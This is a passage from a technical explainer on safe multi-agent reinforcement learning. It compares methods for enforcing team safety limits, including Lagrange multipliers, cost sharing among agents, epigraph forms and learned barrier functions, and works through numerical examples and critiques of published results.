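Real robots would become more careful as λ rose, so the larger figures overstate what would happen. The first figure doesn't have this problem, because a rate of 10⁻⁷ would raise λ by only 1 over the whole of training even if the robots broke the limit on all 100 steps of every run. The published pseudocode slows the rise further by multiplying the excess cost by 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at the paper's discount factor.

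At this rate, the multiplier is in effect a fixed penalty, so its starting value decides the outcome. Zhang and colleagues tried two starting values in simulated navigation and running tasks with a zero budget. With a starting value of 1, the agents did well at the task but often broke the limits, while with a value of 5 they were much safer but performed far worse. In a task where three agents had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals, the team left one agent behind at the lower value and gave up on the goals altogether at the higher one.

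They then raised the rate to 3 × 10⁻³, the lowest value at which the limits affected what MAPPO-Lagrangian learned, and training became unstable. This version performed worst of all the methods on the navigation tasks with three agents. They also tried a version that penalises the worst violation in a run instead of the total. At a rate of 0.1, it learned an unsafe policy. At 0.2 and 0.3, training was unstable and the agents performed the tasks much worse than Def-MARL's. In these runs, the multiplier never stopped rising.

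This evidence comes from the developers of a competing method, who used their own reimplementation and three random seeds. They also tested a zero budget, whereas the original tests used positive ones. But the arithmetic on the learning rate doesn't depend on any experiment, and it affects how to read other comparisons, because two papers can both report results for "MAPPO-Lagrangian" when the multiplier barely moved in one and could change by hundreds in the other.

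A plot of λ over training would show most of these problems. If λ stays flat, the designer has chosen a fixed penalty, perhaps without knowing it. If it never stops rising, that suggests a zero budget or a limit that the agents cannot meet. If it swings regularly, the rate may be too high, or there may be no single multiplier that leads independent agents to the best safe policy, as with the two robots carrying hot liquid.

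### Learning the right price

Recent work suggests that the multiplier's rate of change matters even with a positive budget. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) trains a team mostly inside a world model, a simulator learned from recorded runs. The model predicts the reward and each agent's cost, and one multiplier weighs the team's cost. The program adjusts that multiplier using costs from real runs, so errors in the simulator don't distort it directly.

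On continuous tasks with a speed limit, the new method, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian all ended training within the limit. With the same number of real interactions, the new method earned between 2.8 and 12 times the reward of the older two. On most tasks, the older methods needed at least ten times as many interactions to match it. For a team of physical robots, each extra interaction is another chance of an accident, so a method that meets its budget by the end of training can still be risky to train.

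The new method has trouble with its multiplier too. Under a tight limit on one continuous task, λ rose too slowly and the agents exceeded the limit. A learning rate ten times as high met the limit but lowered the reward. Shmueli and Shperberg then replaced the learned multiplier with a fixed one that weighted cost and reward equally, after rescaling both advantages to the same spread. This met the limit with no loss of reward, which suggests that the failure came from how λ was adjusted, not from poor cost predictions. But they tested fixed weights on only one task per benchmark, and equal weighting may not suit other budgets. In their other benchmark, a combat game with discrete actions where the cost was lost units, a weight five times as high made the agents avoid fighting, and they won no battles.

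## Sharing out responsibility for a team violation

A Lagrange multiplier sets how heavily a violation counts, but it doesn't identify which agent should change its behaviour. When the limit applies to the team's joint behaviour, agents that need to learn different things must all learn from the same number. Credit assignment means working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result, and researchers have mostly studied it for rewards. A well-known method, COMA, compares the team's result with the average result across one agent's alternative actions, keeping the other agents' actions the same. Fewer methods do something similar for safety costs.

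### Three robots and one package

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with three robots that push a package to the right, towards an obstacle. To get past, one robot should start pushing upwards while the other two keep pushing right. If all three receive the same penalty when the package comes too close, the two that were pushing usefully also learn to stop, and the package stalls.

Equal penalties don't point in the wrong direction on average, but they are noisy. If a robot's push has no effect on the cost, high and low costs follow it equally often, and they cancel out with enough data. Suppose each robot adds a random sideways push, drawn from the same bell curve, and the package moves towards the obstacle by 0.7 times the first push, 0.2 times the second and 0.1 times the third. In the runs where the package is closer to the obstacle than average, the first robot was pushing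 away from it 10% of the time. The third was pushing away 46% of the time, so almost half of its penalties follow pushes that helped.

### From a team score to individual costs

Zheng and colleagues' method, SafeDiSTL, gives each agent its own share of the team's cost. It starts from a requirement written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time, such as "always keep the package clear of the obstacles". Each run gets a score for this requirement, called its robustness. For an "always" requirement, robustness is the smallest safety margin at any step, so a negative score means the team broke the limit.

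Suppose the margins in a four-step run are 0.5, −0.1, −0.5 and −0.3. The score is −0.5. A step is penalised only by how much it increases the worst violation so far, so the penalties for the four steps are 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.

The program then has to divide the cost of 0.4 at the third step among the robots. To do this, it calculates how much a small change in each robot's action at that step would have changed the score of the whole run. It uses a differentiable simulator, which can calculate how its output responds to small changes in its input. The calculation follows each action through to the end of the run, so it includes delayed effects.

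The exact minimum is awkward here because it depends on a single moment. The program therefore differentiates a smooth version,

smooth score = −(1/β) log Σ exp(−β × margin)

where the sum runs over all steps and all parts of the requirement, and β controls the smoothing. With β = 10, the third step of the example has 87% of the influence on the smooth score, the fourth 12% and the second just under 2%. The smooth score serves only to calculate influence. The cost itself still comes from the exact margins.

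Each agent's influence z is the length of its gradient, and its share w is z divided by the total for all agents at that step. If the influences are 1.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An agent's cost is then

number of agents × team cost × share

For the step with a team cost of 0.4, this gives 3 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.84 for the first robot, 0.24 for the second and 0.12 for the third. The mean is still 0.4, so the division doesn't change how much the violation counts overall. If no agent has measurable influence, all get equal shares.

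### Updating the policies and the multiplier

The agents train much as in MAPPO-Lagrangian, except that each agent's cost advantage comes from its own share of the team's cost. A critic estimates each agent's future share from the agent's own observation and the worst violation so far. It needs the second input because the same violation can add to the cost early in a run but not later. A central cost critic predicts the team's cost from the full state, and a penalty keeps the average of the individual predictions close to the central one.

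The multiplier ignores the shares and responds to the average cost C of complete runs:

λ ← λ + η (C − d) / d

where d is the budget and η the learning rate. The program keeps λ between zero and a fixed cap. Dividing by d makes the step independent of the units, so an average cost of twice the budget always raises λ by η. It also rules out a budget of zero.

### Where the shares made a difference

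Zheng and colleagues trained each method with six random seeds on the transport, navigation and traffic tasks. In transport, a run counts as a safe success if the package reaches its goal and always stays at least 2 centimetres from the obstacles. The table gives the percentage of safe successes in runs with one obstacle. The "equal shares" version uses SafeDiSTL's cost but divides it equally, and the figures are for the better of two ways of adjusting the multiplier.

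| Method | Reached the goal | Kept clear | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no safety limit | 75.7 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| MACPO | 0.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 | 33.4 | 7.0 |
| Equal shares | 8.4 | 75.3 | 5.6 |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2 | 82.0 | 35.6 |

The comparison with equal shares is the most informative, because both versions use the same cost and one policy network for all three robots. With equal shares, the robots kept the package clear almost as often but rarely delivered it, much like the stalled team in the illustration. MACPO never reached the goal and still broke the limit in over 90% of runs. That looks more like failed training than excessive caution, so outperforming MACPO is weak evidence of a better method.

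With two obstacles, SafeDiSTL's safe-success rate fell to 16.2%, compared with 4.5% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. With three, the rates were 3.5% and 2.2%, a difference that could be chance given how much results varied between seeds. The reported gain of 1.6 to 5.1 times comes from these figures. In the hardest setting, SafeDiSTL kept the package clear in 17.4% of runs, fewer than MAPPO-Lagrangian's 21.2%.

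In the navigation task, four agents must pass through two narrow openings while keeping their communication network connected. SafeDiSTL had a safe-success rate of 43.9%, compared with 32.8% for MAPPO-Lagrangian, so the reported 11.1% improvement is in percentage points. The improvement came from reaching the destination more often, in 71.9% of runs compared with 53.0% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. SafeDiSTL's teams stayed connected slightly less often, in 54.7% of runs compared with 56.6%.

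The navigation results also depended heavily on the multiplier. One version with equal shares and an ordinary per-step cost stayed connected in 90% of runs but rarely reached its destination. When Zheng and colleagues changed only the rule for adjusting the multiplier, using a common optimiser called Adam instead, it stayed connected in just 12% of runs. Some of the differences between methods may therefore reflect how well each multiplier suited the task.

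The traffic results don't support dividing the cost unequally between agents. SafeDiSTL completed 71.4% as many trips as MAPPO, compared with 47.6% for MACPO and 42.5% for MAPPO-Lagrangian, which is the reported throughput gain of 50 to 68%. All three methods nearly eliminated overloading in the central region. But equal shares of SafeDiSTL's cost did better still, with 78.6% of MAPPO's trips and almost no overloading. Equal shares of a per-step cost gave only 38.8%, although this varied widely between seeds. How violations are counted therefore probably explains more of the gain than how they are divided. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian used per-step costs, but they also trained a separate network for each agent.

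One possible reason for the contrast is that the six regions affect the centre in similar ways, since a vehicle adds one to the centre's occupancy wherever it comes from. Equal shares of responsibility are then roughly right. In transport, one robot may push the package straight at the obstacle while another that isn't touching the package may have no effect on it.

### Influence is not the same as fault

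An agent's share measures how much its action mattered, not whether the action helped or harmed. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and acknowledge that the resulting updates are a biased estimate of the true gradient of the team's cost.

The bias can discourage an agent from helping. Suppose two robots are pushing a package towards a pillar and the third stays away. The worst violation grows by 0.4, and the third robot has a cost of 0 because it has no influence. If it pushes back, the violation might grow by only 0.3. But if all three robots now have equal influence, the third robot's cost is 3 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.3. Helping has therefore raised its own cost from 0 to 0.3, even though it lowered the team's from 0.4 to 0.3. With equal shares throughout, the third robot's cost would also have fallen from 0.4 to 0.3.

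Timing causes another problem, because the shares at a given step depend on the actions taken at that step. A heavy package may keep sliding after a robot shoves it and lets go. If it comes too close to the pillar two seconds later, the robots still touching it receive the whole cost. The critic can pass an agent's costs back to its earlier actions, but this doesn't penalise the shove, because the robot that gave it received none of the cost.

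A COMA-style counterfactual comparison could avoid the first problem, since it would show that the violation was smaller with the third robot's push than without it. The experiments did not include such a baseline for costs, so they don't show whether SafeDiSTL's gradients do better than this older method.

The gradients are also hard to obtain. Contact between objects often makes a simulator's response abrupt, so the effect of a small change in an action is a poor guide to the effect of a larger one. Zheng and colleagues suggest changing each action slightly and running the simulator again. Three robots with two force components each would need six extra runs for every step at which the worst violation grows. If it grows at 20 steps, a single training run needs 120 partial reruns. This is impossible on physical robots because nobody can repeat a run exactly with only one push changed.

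SafeDiSTL trains its agents centrally, and they also had a lot of information when acting. Each robot in the transport task observed the positions and velocities of both teammates, the package and every obstacle. In the traffic task, all six regions received the central region's queues and exit conditions. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the method would work for agents that can see only their immediate surroundings.

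Agents can train under shared limits without a central coordinator. In *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Kahe and Kebriaei, 2024), each agent keeps its own estimate of the multipliers and brings it into agreement with the others' estimates. This gives the agents a common penalty weight for violations but doesn't identify which agent caused one.

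### Passing on what has changed

Agents can also coordinate their corrections without dividing the cost. In 2023, Okawa, Dan and colleagues proposed information-sharing constrained policy optimisation (IsCPO) for teams with a global cost. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, the agents update in random order, as in Gu and colleagues' MACPO algorithm, and each passes information about its update to the next. Later agents can account for the effect of earlier changes on the shared limit.

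This would stop two robots from using the same spare speed, because the second would know that the first had already taken it. SafeDiSTL has no such step. Its agents update together, so two of them can still use the same slack or both make a correction that only one needed to make.

But the order of updates does not reflect which agent is responsible for a violation. If the team is over its limit, the first agent to update may have to make most of the correction, even if another agent caused the problem and could fix it with less harm to task performance. A random order spreads this burden among the agents over many rounds, but does not direct it to the right one.

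### Large groups and pairs

Credit assignment is easier if agents are interchangeable. In *Constrained multiagent reinforcement learning for large agent population*, Ling, Singh and colleagues (2022) study teams in which only the number and types of agents in each situation matter, not their identities. They found that standard multiplier methods perform poorly in such teams because they don't identify the agents that contribute most to a violation. Their alternative, fictitious multi-agent reinforcement learning, kept violations low in maritime traffic and vehicle routing and needed far less data than earlier methods.

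Suppose a strait is limited to 10 ships, and 12 ships from a fleet of 100 are in it. Giving every ship an equal penalty would also penalise the 88 ships elsewhere. Counts of ships by location are enough to tell the two groups apart, however large the fleet. Such counts would not help the three robots with the package, because the effect of a push depends on where each robot stands and which way the package is already moving.

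*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), divides the cost among pairs of agents instead. One network estimates each pair's future reward, another estimates its safety cost, and the agents exchange messages to find a good joint action. The designer can change the multiplier without retraining. In navigation tasks with up to ten agents, the method offered better trade-offs between reward and safety than MAPPO-Lagrangian.

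Costs defined on pairs of agents suit collision limits, since every collision between agents involves two of them. The theory requires the team's cost to be a sum over pairs, and each agent's next state to depend only on its own state and action. The longest link in a communication network breaks the first condition because it is a maximum, not a sum. A shared package breaks the second because it moves in response to all three robots. The method also chooses the action with the highest estimated value, which is simple to find in a short list of actions but not among continuous forces.

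Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also assume that strong duality holds for independent policies whenever some policy stays strictly below the limit. The two robots carrying hot liquid are a counterexample, because always going slow keeps them strictly below the limit, but strong duality still fails.

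## Training for zero violations

With a safety budget of zero, a Lagrange multiplier can only rise, and training tends to become unstable. Researchers have developed two main alternatives for constraints that must hold at every step. Epigraph methods search for the lowest task cost at which the agents can stay safe. Barrier methods limit how much of the safety margin the agents can use up in one step.

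### The epigraph form

Let J(π) be the task cost of a joint policy π, which is the negative of its reward. Let h(π) be its worst violation, the largest value of h for any agent at any step. The problem is to

minimise J(π) subject to h(π) ≤ 0

The epigraph form adds a number z that acts as a ceiling on the task cost:

minimise z subject to h(π) ≤ 0 and J(π) ≤ z

Lowering z forces the cost down with it, so the best policy is the same. Two numbers are both at most zero exactly when the larger one is, so the problem can also be written as

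minimise z subject to min over π of max{h(π), J(π) − z} ≤ 0

This splits the work into two problems. For a given ceiling, the inner problem finds the policy that comes closest to meeting both the ceiling and the safety limit. The outer problem then finds the lowest ceiling at which that policy meets both.

Suppose a team has only three policies. The last three columns give max{h, J − z} for different ceilings.

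| Policy | Task cost J | Worst violation h | z = 4 | z = 5 | z = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 5 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| C | 9 | −0.5 | 5 | 4 | −0.5 |

With a ceiling of 4, the smallest value is 0.2, so no policy is both safe and within the ceiling. With a ceiling of 5, policy B has a value of exactly 0, and any lower ceiling leaves all three values above zero. The answer is therefore z = 5 and policy B, which has the lower cost of the two safe policies. The ceiling also controls how cautious the team is, since the solution to the inner problem is the unsafe policy A at z = 4 and the most cautious policy, C, at z = 10.

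Training with a multiplier would instead require finding the right weight λ for violations. With a penalty of λ × max{0, h}, policy A's total is 3 + 0.2λ and policy B's is 5, so B has the lower total only when λ exceeds 10. If A's violation were only 0.002, λ would have to exceed 1,000, while the right ceiling would still be 5. The ceiling is also subtracted from the task cost, not used as a multiplier, so a high ceiling doesn't cause the huge policy updates that a high multiplier does.

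### How Def-MARL trains a team

So and Fan used the epigraph form for single agents in 2023, and Zhang and colleagues extended it to teams in 2025 with Def-MARL. Training is central and works as follows:

1. The program draws a random starting state and a random ceiling z.
2. Each agent acts on its local observation and the current ceiling. One network therefore holds a whole family of policies, from hasty to cautious.
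3. After each step, the program subtracts that step's task cost from the ceiling.
4. A central critic learns the task cost still to come, V^l. A local critic learns each agent's worst future violation, V_i^h, from what that agent observes.
5. The agents update their policy as in MAPPO, with advantages based on max{V_i^h, V^l − z}.

The subtraction in step 3 keeps the ceiling equal to the cost allowed for the rest of the run. If the team starts with a ceiling of 5 and the first step of the run has a cost of 0.4, the ceiling drops to 4.6. The state and the remaining ceiling then contain all the past information the critics need, so they can learn from one step to the next instead of only from complete runs.

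Neural networks have difficulty telling small violations from zero, so Zhang and colleagues add 0.5 to h when an agent is unsafe and subtract 0.5 when it is safe. In their tests, agents are discs with a radius of 0.05. If the centres of two agents are 0.08 apart, the discs overlap by 0.02 and h becomes 0.52. If the centres are 0.12 apart, there is a gap of 0.02 between the discs and h becomes −0.52.

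### Choosing a ceiling while acting

The trained agents still need a value for z, so at every time step each agent searches for the smallest ceiling z_i at which its own safety critic predicts no violation. Standard root-finding methods solve this quickly because z_i is a single number. Connected agents can then share their results and all adopt the largest, z = max z_i.

The search does not use the task cost, which only the central critic can estimate. In the three-policy example, the solution to the inner problem switches from A to B once z passes 4.8, because 5 − 4.8 equals A's violation of 0.2. An agent that checks only safety would stop just above 4.8 instead of at 5, but end up with the same policy.

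Zhang and colleagues state a theorem that the largest z_i equals the ceiling a central planner would choose, provided that no two ceilings lead to the same cost. The theorem is false as stated. The proof shows that raising the ceiling above the planner's choice doesn't increase the team's worst violation, and then applies this result to each agent separately. But one agent's violation can increase even when the team's worst violation doesn't.

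For example, suppose one robot can choose among routes with task costs from 0 to 4, and the team's worst violation on a route with cost c is 0.3 − 0.1c. Only robot 2 is in danger on routes with costs up to 1, and only robot 1 is in danger on routes with higher costs. For a ceiling z, the inner problem balances 0.3 − 0.1c against c − z, which gives c = (z + 0.3) / 1.1. Every ceiling from 0 to 4 therefore leads to a different cost, as the theorem requires. Robot 1 is already safe at z = 0, and robot 2 becomes safe just above z = 0.8. The robots agree on the larger of these two ceilings, which puts robot 1 over the limit by about 0.2. Both robots are safe only when z is at least 3.

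The robots could avoid this by rechecking the agreed ceiling and raising it until neither predicts a violation. The published results don't depend on the theorem, because the agents in the main tests didn't exchange ceilings.

### A margin for prediction errors

An agent that looks for the lowest ceiling its critic predicts is safe will tend to find one where the critic underestimates the worst violation. To allow for this, Def-MARL can require the predicted worst violation to be at most −ξ instead of 0. Zhang and colleagues tested several values of ξ in a task where three agents spread out along a line. The safety rate is the share of agents that stay safe for a whole run.

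| Safety margin ξ | Safety rate | Task cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 0.108 |
| 0.4 | 98.6% | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.127 |

With no margin, 6.6% of agents broke the limit. The largest margin removed every observed violation and raised the task cost by about 25%. A designer can change the margin, ξ, after training, because the policy already covers a range of ceilings. Zhang and colleagues set ξ to 0.4 in their other simulations.

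### Def-MARL's results

Zhang and colleagues tested Def-MARL on eight simulated tasks, with three random seeds and 32 starting conditions per trained team. In six tasks, three agents chose continuous accelerations to reach goals, get through a corridor or form a shape without hitting one another or an obstacle. One of these tasks also required the agents to stay connected. In the other two, agents shared control of running robots that had to keep clear of a moving wall.

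Def-MARL had the best combination of safety and task cost on all eight tasks. It was about as safe as the most cautious versions of MAPPO-Lagrangian and of a fixed-penalty method, at a much lower task cost. In the six navigation tasks, its safety rate was between 97.9% and 99.0%, so it came close to zero violations but did not eliminate them. With three agents and a rate of 97.9%, as many as 6.3% of runs could include a violation.

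Zhang and colleagues also report that Def-MARL needs no tuning between tasks, which is largely true, except that the designer must choose z_max, the highest ceiling used in training, separately for each task. In one navigation task, changing z_max by up to 50% made little difference. Reducing it to a quarter of its original value lowered the safety rate from 99.0% to 93.8%, because the agents sometimes needed ceilings they had never trained with. Doubling it left safety unchanged but raised the task cost by about 40%.

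Exchanging ceilings had little effect. The safety rate rose in two of the six navigation tasks, fell in three and stayed the same in one, never changing by more than about one percentage point. The task cost rose slightly in all six, which makes sense because agents that adopt the largest ceiling behave more cautiously. The difference in safety was also small in a test with up to 512 agents.

The hardware tests used small Crazyflie drones. Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL with model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly uses a model to plan a short way ahead and carries out the start of the plan. Three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals, from 16 random starting positions.

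| Controller | Goals assigned in advance? | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL | No | 100% |
| Centralised predictive control | No | 0% |
| Centralised predictive control | Yes | 87.5% |
| Decentralised predictive control | Yes | 62.5% |

The centralised controller's score of 0% is a poor measure of its safety. The task cost depended on the distance from each goal to the nearest drone, so the controller sent only the closest drone ahead and left the others behind. Assigning the goals to drones solved most of this problem. The decentralised controller's failure had more to do with safety. Each drone assumed the others would keep their current velocity, and when they didn't, drones came closer together than the limit allowed.

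In another test, two drones had to keep a moving target in view while staying out of a zone around it. With Def-MARL, they lost sight of the target for an average of 86 time steps, compared with 206 under centralised control and 251 under decentralised control. The drones stayed safe in all 16 runs with both Def-MARL and the centralised controller, and in seven with the decentralised one.

These results on real machines are encouraging, but 16 successes out of 16 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17%. A single laptop also ran all the policies, giving each one only the information its drone would have had locally, so the tests don't show how the method copes with slow or lost messages between drones. Zhang and colleagues note that their framework does not account for communication delays, noise or disturbances.

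### Fixing the ceiling during training

Def-MARL assumes that agents act at regular intervals. *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) introduces EPI, a method that adapts the approach to agents that make decisions at irregular times.

In continuous time, the value function has to satisfy a differential equation, and a common technique trains a neural network to satisfy it approximately. Safety limits make this difficult because the value jumps at the edge of the safe region, and networks approximate jumps badly. The epigraph form replaces the jump with a continuous function of the state and z. Wang and colleagues tested this on a small problem with a known solution, and EPI's values and actions closely matched the correct ones. A version that treated violations as an ordinary penalty produced values so large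 that the researchers divided them by 20 to fit the same chart.

EPI also chooses the ceiling during training instead of during execution. For each practice run, the program uses the current critics to calculate

z* = the smallest z for which max{V_cons, V_ret − z} ≤ 0

where V_cons is the predicted worst violation and V_ret the predicted task cost. If the critics predict a safe run, z* is simply the predicted task cost, and training works on lowering that cost. If they predict a violation, no ceiling meets the condition. With the usual convention that the minimum is then infinite, the program cuts z* back to the highest permitted value, and training works on safety. The finished policies don't take z as an input, so the agents have nothing to search for when they act. The drawback is that a designer can't make them more cautious afterwards by changing a margin, as with Def-MARL.

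Wang and colleagues report that EPI had the lowest or nearly the lowest task cost and violation rate in every scenario they tested, including against Def-MARL and DGPPO. They gave all the methods a version of EPI's continuous-time loss, so the comparison doesn't show how the original programs would perform at regular intervals. They attribute Def-MARL's weaker results to noise from its random ceilings. Their sensitivity test doesn't show whether this is right, because it shifted the ceiling by fixed amounts instead of drawing it at random. In that test, ceilings below z* slightly lowered the task cost but led to many more violations, while ceilings above z* reduced violations but raised the task cost.

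### Limiting how fast a margin may shrink

A barrier function B gives each state a number that is at most zero inside a safe region. The size of a negative value is the safety margin. In discrete time, B must satisfy the following condition: from every state x in the region, some joint action leads to a next state x′ with

B(x′) − B(x) + α(B(x)) ≤ 0

The function α determines how quickly the agents may approach the edge. With α(r) = 0.3r, the condition becomes B(x′) ≤ 0.7 B(x). If a state has B = −1, its margin is 1, and the margin must be at least 0.7 after one step and 0.49 after two. After ten steps at the fastest permitted rate, the margin is about 0.03, but it never reaches zero.

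The factor must be below 1, because with α(r) = 1.2r, a margin of 1 would allow B to rise to +0.2, which is outside the region. With a factor of 0, the margin could never shrink, so two robots could never come closer than they were.

Distance alone usually makes a poor barrier function. Take the two braking robots from earlier, with B = 0.5 − gap, a gap of 1.5 metres, a closing speed of 2 metres per second and a combined braking of 1 metre per second squared. Under full braking, with steps of 0.1 seconds, the margin changes as follows:

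| Step | Margin before (m) | Smallest permitted margin after (m) | Margin after full braking (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.805 |
| 2 | 0.805 | 0.564 | 0.620 |
| 3 | 0.620 | 0.434 | 0.445 |
| 4 | 0.445 | 0.312 | 0.280 |

A collision is already unavoidable at the start, yet the robots meet the condition for three steps. At the fourth, they violate it even if they brake fully. A valid barrier function must account for speed as well as distance. Writing one by hand is very difficult for machines with complicated or unknown dynamics.

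### Getting a barrier function from a policy

DGPPO, which Zhang and colleagues also published in 2025, learns the barrier function instead. It relies on the fact that the safety value function V, the worst future violation under a fixed, deterministic policy, is a barrier function. V must satisfy

V(x) = max{h(x), V(x′)}

so V(x′) can never be larger than V(x). If V(x) is negative, 0.7 V(x) is closer to zero than V(x) is, so V(x′) ≤ V(x) ≤ 0.7 V(x) and the condition holds.

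When the two robots brake fully from 3 metres apart, V stays at −0.5, below the required −0.35. The robots may depart from this policy for a step, for example by braking less, as long as V rises no higher than −0.35. A cautious policy that makes no progress can therefore still provide the safety limit for a more useful one.

Even a bad policy produces a valid barrier function, but the safe region may be tiny. For example, if the robots' policy is to keep driving towards each other, the region excludes even states where they are 3 metres apart. The region can grow as the policy improves during training.

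### How DGPPO uses it

Agents need some randomness to explore and to estimate policy gradients, but the result above requires a deterministic policy. DGPPO therefore collects two sets of practice runs. It trains the policy and the task critic on runs where the agents sample their actions, and the barrier function on runs where they always choose their most probable action. Sampling noise would make the worst future violation vary from run to run, even under the same policy. When Zhang and colleagues trained the barrier function on the noisy runs, both safety and task performance got worse.

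For each recorded step, the program then calculates how far the agent exceeded the permitted change:

C = max{0, V(x′) − V(x) + 0.3 V(x)}

If V goes from −1 to −0.8, C is 0 and the agent learns from its ordinary task advantage. If V goes from −1 to −0.5, C is 0.2, and a penalty of νC replaces the task advantage for that step, making the action less likely. The weight ν starts at 1 and doubles halfway through training and again after three quarters, ending at 4. This schedule is fixed, whereas a multiplier would grow with every violation.

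This rule needs no model of the dynamics, because the program only compares recorded states. Its mathematical justification assumes that ignoring the task in unsafe steps stops the task updates from interfering with the safety updates. This would be true if the policy had separate parameters for every state, as in a table. In a neural network, an update for one state also changes the actions in other states, and Zhang and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the assumption holds.

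Their tests still support the rule. In a version that trained agents on the task only when every recorded step was safe, the agents rarely practised it. They stayed safe but ended with a much higher task cost.

### Neighbours that come and go

An agent's observation changes abruptly when another agent enters or leaves its sensor range. If the barrier function jumped at that moment, the agent could break the condition even if its action was safe. DGPPO reduces this problem with attention, which gives each neighbour a learned weight. If distant neighbours have a weight of zero, their arrival doesn't change the barrier function's value.

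The corresponding theorem requires a weight of zero for every neighbour further away than R − 2d, where R is the sensor range and d is the furthest an agent can move in one step. With a range of 0.5, a speed of 1 and steps of 0.03 seconds, this means ignoring agents more than 0.44 away. The condition is much stricter at high speeds. DGPPO's navigation tasks nominally allowed speeds of up to 10 in each direction. Two agents approaching each other at that speed would close a gap of 0.6 in one step, which is more than the sensor range, so each would have to ignore every neighbour. However, limits on acceleration kept agents that started from rest well below that speed. Training also doesn't force the weights to be exactly zero, and the softmax function that attention normally uses can only bring them close to it.

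### DGPPO's results

Zhang and colleagues tested DGPPO with three agents on seven main tasks, including steering vehicles, pushing a package from inside and turning a heavy bar. DGPPO had the lowest task cost on every task among methods with safety rates close to 100%. Results with five and seven agents were similar. DGPPO also trained more steadily than MAPPO-Lagrangian did at a learning rate high enough for the multiplier to matter.

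DGPPO needs twice as much data per update because of its two sets of runs. To check whether this explained its advantage, Zhang and colleagues gave the three best competing methods twice as much data on one task. Some improved and others got worse, but DGPPO still did best.

Their tests of individual components are more informative about why the method works:

- With h itself as the barrier function, the safety rate on a package task fell by about 15%, which fits the braking example above.
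- With no barrier function, so that agents learned only from actual violations, safety was worse still.
- With a factor of 0 in α, the agents were too cautious and had a high task cost. With 1.2 they were unsafe. Other values between 0 and 1 gave similar results.

The comparison without a barrier function suggests that using one has a practical advantage. An agent that learns only from violations is not penalised until it crosses the limit. A barrier function penalises a rapid approach to the limit while some margin remains, so a small prediction error is less likely to cause a violation.

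### Separate policies for safety and the task

Li and Azizan also use the worst future violation, but they give each agent two policies. The safety policy tries only to stay as safe as possible, and the task policy pursues the reward within the region that the safety policies can protect. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. The program calculates the safety value of every state under the current safety policies. The states from which these policies never break the limit form the safe region.
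2. The agents improve their safety policies one at a time, in random order, which can enlarge the region.
3. Outside the region, each task policy copies the safety policy.
4. Inside it, the agents take turns to choose the most rewarding action that keeps the team in the region, given the latest choices of the others.

Taking turns greatly reduces computation. With four robots and 11 speeds each, the program compares 44 options instead of 14,641 joint actions. Taking turns also guarantees that every agent always has a safe action, because the safe region never shrinks between rounds and an agent can therefore keep its previous action.

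Li and Azizan proved that this procedure converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can improve the team's reward by changing only its own policy without leaving the safe region. This equilibrium can be far from the best one. Suppose the corridor robots start at rest and the team's reward is 2a1 + a2. If the first robot updates first, it uses the whole limit and the robots end at (1, 0), with a reward of 2. If the second updates first, they end at (0, 1), with a reward of 1. From there, the first robot can't speed up unless the second slows down, and the second would lower the reward by slowing down alone. The safe region can also be smaller than it could be, because the agents may miss states that only a simultaneous change by several of them could make safe.

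MADAC, the practical version for continuous actions, can't list the safe actions in step 4. It uses neural networks for the policies and values, and it brings back a Lagrange multiplier for each agent. In principle, this multiplier is easier to adjust than one on max{0, h} because a safety value can be positive or negative, so the multiplier can fall as well as rise. Li and Azizan report higher rewards and fewer violations than with existing methods, but the equilibrium theorem applies to the exact procedure, not to MADAC.

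They also considered learning the safe region first and the task afterwards. They expect this to work poorly with neural networks, because a task policy visits different states from a safety policy, and the safety value would be unreliable in the task policy's states.

### Why trained networks do not inherit the guarantees

All four methods come with theorems, and each theorem assumes something that training doesn't provide.

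| Method | What the theory establishes | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL | The right ceiling gives the best safe policy | Exact safety values and the best possible policy for each ceiling; no noise |
| EPI | The continuous-time equation has one correct solution | Predictable motion, no abrupt changes in the dynamics or the constraint, and bounded costs |
| DGPPO | Agents that start in the safe region stay in it | The barrier condition holds in every state of the region; local observations are enough to determine the safety value |
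| Li and Azizan | The policies converge to a generalised Nash equilibrium | Predictable motion, full view of the state, exact values and exact best actions |

A neural network only approximates these values, and it learns them from the states it encounters in training. Its error may be large in rare states without changing the average error much. Def-MARL's theory also has a gap, because the choice of ceiling relies on the best policy for each z, but the convergence result guarantees only a locally optimal policy, which small changes can't improve.

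Small errors matter because these guarantees work step by step. An agent is safe at step 100 only if it stayed in the safe region at all 99 earlier steps. If a learned barrier function allowed an unsafe action on one step in 10,000, independently each time, about 1.3% of 128-step runs would include an unsafe action.

Local observations cause a different kind of error that more training can't remove. A fast robot just outside an agent's sensor range may be about to cause a collision, but the agent's observation is the same as if the robot were not there. No function of that observation can give the correct worst future violation in both cases.

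### Violations during training

None of these methods prevents violations during training. The agents start with untrained policies, and the safety critics learn to recognise violations from runs that contain them. Def-MARL even trains agents to be unsafe in some runs. Its random ceilings include some that no safe policy can meet, and the best response to such a ceiling may be a policy like policy A in the first example, which keeps the cost down by breaking the limit.

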